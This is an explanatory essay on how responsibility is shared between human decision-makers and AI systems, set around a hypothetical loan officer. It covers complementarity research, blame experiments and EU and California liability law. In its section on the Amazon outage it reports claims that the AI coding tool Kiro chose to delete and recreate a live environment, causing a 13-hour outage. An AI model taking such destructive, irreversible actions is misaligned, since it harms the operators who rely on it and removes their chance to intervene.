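The ideal officer follows the model on 50 files. If a manager told this officer to override it more, and she cut back to 50 files but still could not tell which ones to choose, her correct decisions would fall from 54 to 50. She needs to learn about young businesses, or the screen needs to show her where the model is weak. A large reliance loss would point instead to mistaken beliefs about the model's overall accuracy, or to lopsided penalties, which are the manager's responsibility.

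Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI system too much. People did follow it too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. The experiment therefore provided little evidence about combining the two.

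The calculation needs the employee's judgement before seeing the model's advice, a correct answer for each file and enough similar files to reveal a pattern. When every file is different, hindsight overstates how well an ideal decision-maker could do, so the method gives a range for the best possible result. A lender that knows the correct answers only for approved loans would have to pay reviewers to recheck some refusals.

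### How good could the pair be?

If the officer and the model are wrong about the same files, no training in when to trust the model will help much. For a yes-or-no decision, a perfect referee who always picked the right party when they disagreed would fail only when both were wrong. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the formula for how often that happens:

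Chance that both are wrong = *h* × *m* + *r* × √(*h*(1 − *h*) × *m*(1 − *m*))

Here *h* and *m* are the error rates of the human and the model, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated, and 1 if they have equal error rates and always err together. The table applies the formula to an officer and a model, each right 80% of the time.

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Best possible accuracy |
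|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 89.6% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 83.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |

Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that when the correlation between the two parties is above a certain limit, no rule that uses only their answers and their stated confidence in each can beat the better party. In image-recognition data, pairs below the estimated limit gained 4.2 points over the better party, while pairs above it gained 0.3, which may be due to chance. The simple formula for the limit holds only when both parties are little better than a coin toss, so a lender with an accurate model should not use it to set a target.

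Experiments from 2026 show a wide gap between the possible and actual gains from combining human and AI judgments. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of people were right on 62.5% of questions and an AI model on 65.3%, but picking the correct answer whenever either had it would have reached 78.0%. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two AI models. A person may therefore add more to a model's judgment than a second, equally accurate model would.

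In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI model alone answered 68.9% of questions correctly. People answering independently were right on another 8.9%, which the model got wrong. Choosing between the model's and the person's answers by confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%. The model was often about as confident when wrong as when right.

A lender also has to decide how much weight to give a model whose current accuracy it does not know. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied when a person can use such advice and be sure of doing no worse on average. If the person's errors and the AI system's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, a cautious use of the advice is guaranteed to help, provided the AI system is known to have at least some skill. If their errors tend to go the same way, a guarantee requires:

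Largest plausible link between their errors < smallest plausible link between AI prediction and truth × share of noise in the human's judgement

The links are covariances, which measure how far two quantities move together. If the AI system's link with the truth is at least 0.3 and half of the variation in the officer's judgement is noise, the link between their errors must be below 0.15 for the guarantee to hold. Better officers have less noise in their judgement, so the guarantee is hardest to give to them. Byun and Wilder found that the errors of language models and human forecasters tended to go in the same direction. Asking the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced this tendency but did not reliably remove it.

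Even when the officer and the model err on different files, someone has to know which files those are. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, show that a system for assigning cases must identify where each party is better, and that it cannot do so when the human uses information the system cannot observe. Software could not send the bakery's file to the one officer who knows about the landlord's plans, because those plans are not in its data.

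### Putting a number on responsibility

Some researchers have tried to measure each party's share of responsibility directly. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory, which measures uncertainty. In a simple version of their measure:

Human share = uncertainty about the decision once the model's recommendation is known ÷ uncertainty about the decision beforehand

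The officers' share is 0% if they always follow the model, because knowing its recommendation then removes all uncertainty about their decision, and 100% if their decisions are unrelated to its recommendations. For the month when officers overrode 100 of 1,000 recommendations, the formula gives them a share of 51%, far above the override rate of 10%.

To use the measure, the lender needs to know how often each combination of recommendation and decision occurs, and those frequencies have to stay stable. It does not need to know whether the model or the officer was right. This is convenient, but it is also a serious weakness, because officers who overrode the same numbers of recommendations at random would also score 51%.

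The simple version can also count agreement as influence. Applied to the Dane County figures, it gives the judge 83% of the responsibility in cases where the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation and 91% in cases where the judge did not, although the second figure should be 100%. About half of the algorithm's apparent share therefore came from the judge and the algorithm reaching the same conclusion separately. An organisation could discover this only by hiding the advice in some cases.

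Another approach is to work out what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of responsibility as 1 ÷ (*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's choice. If the officer could have stopped the bakery's loan by refusing it, *k* is 0 and her responsibility is 1. If she would have refused had the model advised it, the model's recommendation also scores 1, and so may the manager's choice of cut-off. The scores need not add up to 1, so nobody can use them to divide a loss.

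Responsibility scores depend on how the lender arranges approvals. If any one of three officers can approve a loan and all three do, two of them would have to change their minds before the third could block the loan. Each officer scores one-third. The lender could lower everyone's score by adding officers who approve every loan without reading the file.

This method needs a reliable account of what each party would have done in other circumstances. The lender cannot rerun the officer's decision with different advice. A randomised trial estimates how often advice changes decisions on average, but that doesn't establish whether it changed her decision about the bakery.

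Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from causal responsibility because blame depends on what people believed before they acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner without knowing which of them has the only live bullet. The one with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of one-tenth. Conversely, a loan officer who checks everything and is unlucky can have the same causal score as one who never opened the file, but she deserves less blame.

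### Estimates that expire

All these estimates describe particular people working with a particular model, and the lender replaces the model every month. Suppose it wants to know whether showing the advice raises the accuracy of decisions from 80% to 83%. For a good chance of detecting the difference, it needs about 2,600 files in each group, which is more than five months of applications. Even if reviewers can establish the right answers immediately, the lender will have released five new versions by then. If it has to wait for repayments, it will have released more than a dozen further versions by the time the results are complete.

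The result is then an average over several versions of the model. By the time it is available, the officers' reliance loss, their discrimination loss and the correlation between their errors and the model's may all have changed.

Retraining the model can also spread the effect of a course from one trial group to the other. If the lender retrains a single model on all officers' decisions, the decisions of officers who took the course soon affect the advice given to those who didn't. The difference between the groups may then shrink even though the course worked.

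The lender could keep the model fixed until the trial ends and accept that it will become outdated. Or it could test monthly retraining as a whole, by comparing officers who see whichever version is current with officers who see none. This comparison would help the lender decide whether to keep the arrangement, as long as the model team keeps retraining the same way, but it would not show whether the version that scored the bakery was at fault.

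The lender could get some warning of changes by running a permanent trial that hides the advice on a random 5% of files, or 50 a month. After a year it would have 600 such files, enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points between decisions with and without advice, but probably not a difference of three.

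## Who gets blamed when a shared decision goes wrong

When the bakery defaults, the lender probably won't have trial results to consult, but the head of credit will still call a meeting, and people there will blame somebody. Whom they blame can depend on things that have little to do with the cause of the loss, such as what the company calls its software.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the system and of the company behind it.

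Elish drew on well-known accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close, not that it had closed. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice in doing because of automation. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

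The operators and the pilots did make mistakes, but Elish argues that their share of the blame was larger than their share of control, since other people had designed the control panel, the autopilot and the training. Testing her idea properly would require measuring both blame and control, and most experiments measure only blame.

Blame can also move from people to software. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) quotes Amit Shah, the chief executive of a software company, as saying that calling an AI agent an "autonomous decision maker" permits "blame laundering with better vocabulary". The article adds that the usual remedy, naming one human owner for each agent, may just pass the blame to the nearest employee, who might not have designed the system or been able to stop it.

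### Drafts by Alex and ALEX-3

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether managers check work differently when their company treats its AI system as a colleague. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 857 of them returned a week later for an experiment. The analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

Each manager had 20 minutes to review five documents containing planted errors. Finance managers received budgets, and human resources managers received job descriptions. Everyone in the same field received the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied what each manager read about who had drafted them. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who had joined their team six months earlier and appeared on the department's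 organisation chart. A third group read the same about Alex, a human employee.

Across the whole sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes, including how many errors managers caught, how much help they asked for and how they assigned responsibility.

The researchers did find differences among managers whose employers already listed AI agents on organisation or workflow charts. In the original survey, 23% of managers worked for such an employer. The table shows the results for this group. Its last column is the AI tool average plus the estimated effect of the label.

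| Managers whose firms list AI agents on their charts | Draft by an "AI tool" | Draft by an "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Managers who asked for a further review | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they gave the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The requests for further review came from a version of the task that paid managers for asking if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and charged them a penalty for asking if they had caught most of them. (When asking carried no penalty, nearly everyone asked.) Some of the extra requests were therefore sensible. In this group, managers who reviewed the AI employee's drafts were better at asking for help when they needed it, but they needed it partly because they had caught fewer errors.

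Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers feel a tool's draft is their own work but an employee's draft is somebody else's. One manager they interviewed said of an AI system's mistake that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* describes workers who said "Kevin made a mistake" when an AI system named Kevin got something wrong.

Kevin cannot answer for the mistake, though. A company can warn, retrain or dismiss a human employee who drafts a bad budget, but nobody gives software a performance review, as Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026). Wiles and colleagues call the result an accountability wedge, a gap between the party people see as responsible and the people the organisation can hold responsible.

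These findings come from a preliminary draft dated March 2026 and should be replicated before a company relies on them. If 23% of the managers in the experiment also worked for firms with AI agents on their organisation charts, the group contained fewer than 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. The evidence that the label affected this group differently was strong for requests for further review, weaker for errors caught and borderline for responsibility.

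The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they did not randomly assign managers to employers. Firms with AI agents on their organisation charts tended to be larger, and the managers surveyed there tended to be more junior. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI explained the pattern, but none of these reproduced it.

The draft found that the "AI employee" label had no significant effect on worries about job security, although Fortune reported that managers assigned an AI employee were 7% more concerned about AI replacing their roles. In the draft's survey, managers worried more about their jobs if their leaders described AI as a teammate, but this is a correlation.

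### An AI partner at the bank

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* reports four experiments with contrary results. Participants recruited online read about a two-member team that processed bank loans, made up of a person and either an AI system or a second person. An internal investigation had found the team responsible for an error, but participants were not told which member had made it. They then divided responsibility between the two on a scale of 0 to 100.

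In some versions, participants imagined being on the team. In others, they judged an employee they had read about. The table shows the average share of responsibility they gave to themselves or to that employee.

| The team's error | Whom participants judged | Partner was an AI system | Partner was a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified client finances | An employee | 65.6 | 51.4 |
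| Wrong file numbers | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans that clients could not afford | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discriminatory lending, second test | An employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Discriminatory lending, second test | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 |

People gave the human between 7 and 14 points more blame when the partner was an AI system. The largest gap may be 13 points, because the paper gives two slightly different averages for the falsified finances case. The seriousness of the error made no clear difference. The result also held when people judged themselves, which is fairly surprising because people usually try to avoid blame.

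The effect was not always large enough to put most of the responsibility on the human. In the first experiment, participants with an AI partner took more responsibility than they would have with a human partner, but they still assigned slightly more than half of it to the AI.

The researchers attribute the shift in responsibility to a belief that an AI system has less autonomy than a person because it works within limits that others set. Participants in the second experiment rated the human as far more autonomous than the AI system, and this difference statistically accounted for 5.3 points of an overall effect of about 12. The researchers measured these beliefs without trying to change them, so this is only moderate evidence that the beliefs caused the shift. They also tested whether people took more responsibility because AI threatened their self-worth or because of beliefs about whether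 AI has a mind, but neither explained the result.

The main weakness of these experiments is that participants could blame only the two team members. A participant might have thought that an AI system cannot be responsible for anything and that the fault lay with the vendor or with the manager who set up the team. The scale included neither, so participants who didn't want to blame the AI system had to blame the employee. The experiments therefore show that people prefer blaming a human colleague to blaming an AI system when those are the only choices, but not that they prefer blaming an employee to blaming the bank.

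The participants also read about an imaginary team, with no job or bonus at risk. The researchers did not register their plans in advance.

### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments make different comparisons, which may be why they seem to contradict each other. The bank experiments compare an AI system with a person. The most striking result from Wiles and colleagues comes from comparing an AI system called an employee with one called a tool.

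Wiles and colleagues also included a group who believed a person had drafted the documents, so their figures can be used for the first comparison too. The table shows roughly how much responsibility the managers assigned to themselves.

| Who drafted the documents | Firms without AI agents on their charts | Firms with AI agents on their charts |
|---|---|---|
| "AI tool" | 62% | 51% |
| "AI employee" | 62% | 42% |
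| "Human employee" | 56% | 57% |

At firms without AI agents on their organisation charts, managers took about 6 points more responsibility when they believed AI had written the draft than when they believed a person had. The bank experiments showed a difference in the same direction. The pattern reversed only at firms with AI agents on their charts, where managers took about 15 points less responsibility for an AI employee's draft than for a human employee's. The estimates for these firms come from small groups, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But the two studies' results may differ only for workplaces where people are used to treating AI as a member of staff.

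The participants also had different roles. In the bank experiments, the human and the AI system worked side by side, with no sign that either supervised the other. The managers were reviewing a subordinate's draft, which makes it easier to see the mistakes as someone else's.

Ambiguity may also matter. The bank participants knew that the team had caused harm but not how, so they may have fallen back on a general belief that people are in charge of machines. The managers knew who had supposedly drafted the documents and how carefully they themselves had checked them. The managers also answered a different question, since the researchers asked whom they held accountable for the documents without describing any resulting harm.

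Neither study varied all these conditions, so this reconciliation is a conjecture. If it is right, both effects could harm a loan officer whose employer gives its credit model a name and puts it on the organisation chart. She might check the model's recommendations less carefully because she sees them as a colleague's work. After a default, the head of credit might blame her more than if she had worked with a human colleague, because the model is only software.

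### Explaining a decision that the system made

The experiments measure blame but show little about how much control employees have at work, which interviews can help to establish. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in US healthcare, finance and management about AI systems they used regularly. Each interview took place at the person's workplace and lasted about 90 minutes. The researchers asked who made the important decision, who could change it, who had to explain it and who suffered if it went wrong.

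They found three arrangements.

| Role of the AI system | Who decides | What the worker has to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, as in the hospitals | The worker | The worker's own decision |
| Arbiter, as in the banks | The system | Explaining the system's decision to customers |
| Manager, as in staff scheduling | The system sets the expected course | Any departure from it |

The doctors kept both the final decision and the responsibility for it. A radiologist wanted the system to warn him when its performance might be poor, for example because the images were unlike those it was trained on. Such warnings make it fairer to hold him accountable, because he can tell which results to doubt.

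The bank staff were in a harder position because automated systems approved or refused loans, and the staff told customers the result. One banker said customers ask her why the bank refused them, and "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". A loan officer described two customers in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and all he could tell them was "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry."

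Two branch managers had seen the system refuse customers because of bankruptcies that followed medical bills or natural disasters. Their experience suggested that these refusals were mistakes, so they could not defend them, but the system gave them few ways to add the missing facts or change the result.

Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that a worker remains accountable for an outcome after some or all of the authority over it has moved to an AI system. It resembles Elish's idea, but it can exist before anything goes wrong and even if nobody blames the worker. The bankers had to explain decisions every day, including refusals that may have been correct.

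In the third arrangement, workers could often deviate from the system's advice but had to justify doing so. A recruiting director said his team usually accepted the system's suggestion, and that any other choice "feels like the decision that needs defending". This is an everyday version of the lopsided penalties that can make a loan officer follow advice she thinks is wrong. In a restaurant chain, when someone came in to check that the crew was following the scheduling system, the crew complied for a while, then went back to its own habits.

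The hypothetical loan officer is formally in the first arrangement because she can override the model. If she has only four minutes per file and must defend every override, she may in practice be in one of the other two. The head of credit can find out which arrangement applies by asking what the officer could have done about a particular score and what consequences the officer would have faced for doing it.

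The bankers wanted information they could pass on to customers, such as which facts had led to a refusal and what a customer could change. They also needed a way to record circumstances the system had missed. An explanation written only to help a banker trust the system would meet neither need.

Sixteen interviews can show that these arrangements exist, but not how common they are. The interviewees in each role also came mostly from one industry, so the bankers' frustrations may have more to do with banking than with the system's authority. The researchers did not interview the executives who chose the systems, who might have described the division of authority differently. They note a similar pattern in other recent research, where frontline supervisors ended up accountable for algorithmic decisions they could neither fully understand nor contest.

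### How much choice makes people feel responsible?

Employers often keep an employee in the process so that somebody is responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) examined whether this works when software restricts the employee's options. In their experiment, 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to select one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest.

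In the first nine flights, participants with a single available action chose correctly more often than the others. Having two or four actions instead of six did not clearly improve accuracy. In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the other groups. They also felt they knew less and had contributed less to the crash. The number of actions made no significant difference as long as there were at least two. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups.

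Participants with only one available action could still have refused it, but they almost never did, probably because refusing could not save the drone. Their formal right to refuse therefore did not make them feel as responsible as people with a real alternative. An employer that keeps an officer only to click "approve" should not expect her to feel that the decision is hers.

In the last flight, participants with two or more actions felt more responsible for the crash, although none of their options would have prevented it. This may be partly because they had made more mistakes in the earlier flights. Still, the result suggests that people who are given a choice can accept blame for an outcome they could not have changed. A manager could exploit this by offering a choice between two equally bad options. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that they should not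 count as human oversight.

The participants were not professional drone operators, and no real drone crashed. The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were or how much others would blame them. For example, a loan officer might feel no responsibility for an approval she merely clicked through, but still be named in the report if the borrower defaults.

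### Surveys with different lists of suspects

Workers give different answers about whom to blame in different surveys, partly because the surveys offer different choices. In a survey by the software company Asana, reported by Startups Magazine, 20% of workers blamed the end user when an AI agent failed, 18% blamed the IT team and 9% blamed the agent's creator. The largest group, 39%, said nobody was responsible or they didn't know who was.

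*Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) describes a survey in which workers blamed leaders and safety teams, not employees, for injuries caused by AI-written safety documents that nobody had reviewed. This supports the suspicion that participants in the bank experiments blamed the employee so much partly because they could not choose anyone higher up. But the situations also differed, because a missing review is more obviously a management failure than an error by a two-member team.

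Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, found a similar range of answers across several studies, including the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board.

Wharton and GBK Collective's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), published in October, compares the views of leaders at large US companies with those of junior and mid-level employees. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* that, as companies give AI systems more autonomy, managers said it was unclear who should be held responsible when things go wrong.

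In a survey of 1,416 people, 67% of the companies covered used AI agents but only 17% let them act autonomously, according to Wharton and GBK Collective's press release *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026). Many of these companies therefore still had a person involved in the work, which is where blame for a shared decision is most open to argument.

In the same survey, 78% of leaders believed that employees received adequate AI training, but only 56% of junior and mid-level employees agreed. This disagreement could affect who gets blamed for a missed error. A leader who thinks staff have had enough training is more likely to see the error as carelessness, while the employee who missed it may see it as a result of poor preparation. The leader usually decides what happens next, although neither view proves who was at fault.

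People also risk little when they answer surveys like these. A manager who tells a researcher that leaders should answer for AI failures may behave differently when the leader is her own boss and the failure has just cost the company money.

### One outage, two accounts

A dispute at Amazon shows how the same failure can look like an employee's error or a machine's. In December 2025, a service that lets Amazon's cloud customers track their spending had an outage of about 13 hours in part of China. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change the system, and that the tool had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

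Amazon denied that AI had caused the outage and blamed user error. It said somebody had misconfigured access permissions, so the engineer's role allowed more than it should have. According to Amazon, the same thing could have happened with any other developer tool or with a change made by hand. The company also said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

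Both accounts could be accurate. The outage would not have happened if the tool had not deleted the environment, or if the permissions had been narrower, so each was a cause by the ordinary test of causation. The disagreement is about which cause to single out, and Amazon had a commercial reason to prefer its version because it sells Kiro to other companies. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge what they knew or what they stood to gain.

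Amazon's argument that a person could have made the same mistake by hand is reasonable but incomplete. An engineer about to delete a live system might have paused to ask a colleague. The permissions alone cannot show whether this engineer would have done so when working without the tool.

"User error" could also refer to a mistake by either the engineer who let the tool proceed or whoever granted the engineer such broad permissions. The new peer review suggests that Amazon saw a weakness in how it had arranged the work, which a more careful engineer or a better coding tool would not necessarily have fixed.

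## What the law requires of the organisation

A court or regulator usually starts with the lender, even though colleagues may argue about whether the loan officer or the model made a mistake. It may then matter whether the officer followed or overrode the model, and whether the model team had retrained the model since anyone last assessed it.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both points in detail, but most of the relevant duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that companies would need were late. The postponed duties concern "high-risk" systems, which, according to the National Law Review, include those used in employment and credit assessment.

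| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act: supporting staff's AI literacy | In force |
| AI Act: high-risk systems for credit, hiring and similar uses | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems in medical devices and some other regulated products | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
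| California's bar on pleading that AI acted autonomously | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| US change control plans for medical devices | In force |

The Act's credit category covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons. It probably includes a model that scores the bakery's owner as a sole trader but not one that scores only companies.

### Providers, deployers and the person in between

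The AI Act places most duties on the provider and the deployer of a system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. A lender that builds its own credit model is both, while a lender that buys one is normally only the deployer. The loan officer is neither, because she uses the model under the lender's authority. These duties remain with the organisations whether she follows the model or overrides it.

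The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works and test its accuracy. It must also make sure people can oversee the system. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. The article mentions systems that only make recommendations, so these duties still apply when a person makes the final decision.

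The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A loan officer with four minutes per file can formally override the model, but a regulator could reasonably doubt that she has enough support to do it well. The lender would have to answer for any lack of support, even if she had approved a bakery's loan without reading its accounts.

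The 2026 amendments did not change this duty, but they relaxed a more general one. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A short course might satisfy the general duty and still leave an officer unqualified to oversee a high-risk credit model.

Deployers must also monitor the system and tell workers before using it in their workplace. They must suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

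The rules on records only partly help the lender reconstruct old decisions. A deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The bakery defaults after twelve months, so a lender that deleted its logs after six would struggle to argue that the period was suitable. Financial institutions must also keep the logs with their other regulatory documents. Even so, an automatic log may not include the officer's reasons.

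Article 14 requires two people to verify a result separately before anyone acts on it, but only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, and even then with exceptions. A lender can satisfy the article with a single officer who sees the model's score before forming her own view.

Under EU data protection law, the model's score can also count as the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to contract with someone. EU law restricts such decisions when they rest solely on automated processing and have serious effects. A court may therefore regard a decision as automated even if an employee approves it at the end.

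### When the employer answers for the employee

Under the long-standing rule of vicarious liability, an employer must compensate people whom its employees wrongfully harm in the course of their work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, excludes from this rule an employee's independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer. Disobeying an instruction does not usually take an act outside the scope of the job. A hospital that forbade its radiologists to override an AI system would probably still be liable if one of them carelessly did so while treating a patient and caused harm.

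The radiologist whom Lang and colleagues describe defers to a more accurate AI system and misses a cancer. Suppose a hospital employs him and the patient's family sues the hospital for negligence.

| What the radiologist did | Likely basis for a claim against the hospital |
|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice without looking at the scan | His negligence, for which the hospital answers as his employer |
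| Followed wrong advice after a careful examination | Only the hospital's own negligence, if there was any |
| Overrode correct advice carelessly | His negligence, for which the hospital answers as his employer |
| Overrode correct advice for a sound clinical reason | Only the hospital's own negligence, if there was any |

The court would ask whether the radiologist took the care a competent radiologist would have taken. Whether he agreed with the AI system would be only part of the evidence. If he did take that care, he committed no wrong for which the hospital could be vicariously liable. The hospital is not automatically liable for the AI system's mistakes either, because the system is not an employee.

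The family would then have to look at what the hospital itself did. It might have bought the system without testing it on its own patients, given radiologists too little time, or installed an update without telling them. Managers make these decisions, so if the employee was careful, the legal argument can shift towards the managers.

The details vary by country. Section 831 of Germany's Civil Code, for example, lets an employer avoid this kind of liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee with due care. Other rules, such as contract law, may still make the employer pay.

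Vicarious liability is rarely relevant to the bakery's default, because the lender itself suffered the loss. It matters more when an outsider has a claim against the lender, for example when an officer overrides the model because of an applicant's race.

### Pleading that the AI did it

Since January 2026, a defendant in California who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not assert that the AI autonomously caused the harm (*Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law). A firm that used AI therefore cannot deny that it or its employee caused the harm on the grounds that the AI acted on its own.

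Those three verbs cover a vendor that built a credit model, a lender that retrained it and, on a natural reading, an officer who relied on it. If the officer were sued personally, she too could not defend herself by saying that the model had acted autonomously.

The statute does not make any of them automatically liable. The claimant still has to establish a claim, for example under California's general duty of ordinary care, which the Legislature cites in its analysis of the bill. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault. The lender could therefore blame the vendor's data, and the vendor could blame the lender's retraining.

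Maggy Krell, the assemblywoman who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems the better description. Matthias argued that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be responsible for everything it does. A defendant in California can no longer make the argument in that form, but can still try to show that the harm was unforeseeable, which was much of Matthias's point.

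A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument without relying on a special statute. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay the passenger about C$800.

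### When retraining makes a new system

Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a provider will have to assess whether its system meets them before releasing it. For credit models, providers carry out this "conformity assessment" themselves. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, a provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same organisation keeps using the system.

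Under Article 3 of the Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects whether the system meets the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

| Change to the credit model | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Monthly retraining on new repayment records, within limits and tests set out in the original assessment | No |
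| An unplanned update that has no effect on compliance | No |
| An unplanned switch to training on officers' decisions, which makes the model less accurate for some applicants | Yes, if it affects compliance |
| Using the model to screen job applicants | Yes, because its purpose has changed |

The second row is harder to apply than it looks, because the lender has to test an update to know whether it affects compliance. The European Commission was still writing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, when the think tank CERRE published *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*.

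The Act also has a special rule for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The lender's model may not fit that description, because it changes only when the model team releases a new version. This should matter little for planned retraining, which the general definition of substantial modification already excludes.

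Whether monthly retraining counts as continuing to learn could matter more for the rule on feedback loops. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A lender creates this risk when it trains its model on officers' decisions that the model's earlier advice has influenced. If monthly retraining does not count as continuing to learn, the rule may not apply. The lender would still have to examine its training data for bias under Article 10, especially where outputs influence future inputs. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find other shortcomings in Article 15 and expect difficulties in applying it.

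The 2026 amendments allow deployers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for this bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. Previously the Act gave this permission only to providers. The new permission doesn't oblige deployers to look for bias.

Systems already in use may be exempt from the high-risk duties for years. Under the amendments, a high-risk credit model that a private lender puts into use before 2 December 2027 comes under those duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The Act's preamble treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But an older model may have no original assessment that could have planned for its retraining, so it is unclear how much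 a lender could change the model before the duties applied.

### When the customer becomes the provider

Retraining can also transfer the provider's duties from a vendor to its customer. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, an organisation becomes the provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

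A lender might buy a credit model and retrain it on its own loans in a way the vendor never assessed. If the change affects compliance, the lender replaces the vendor as provider of the retrained system. A lender could also become a provider without training anything, by adapting a general-purpose chatbot to judge whether people are creditworthy.

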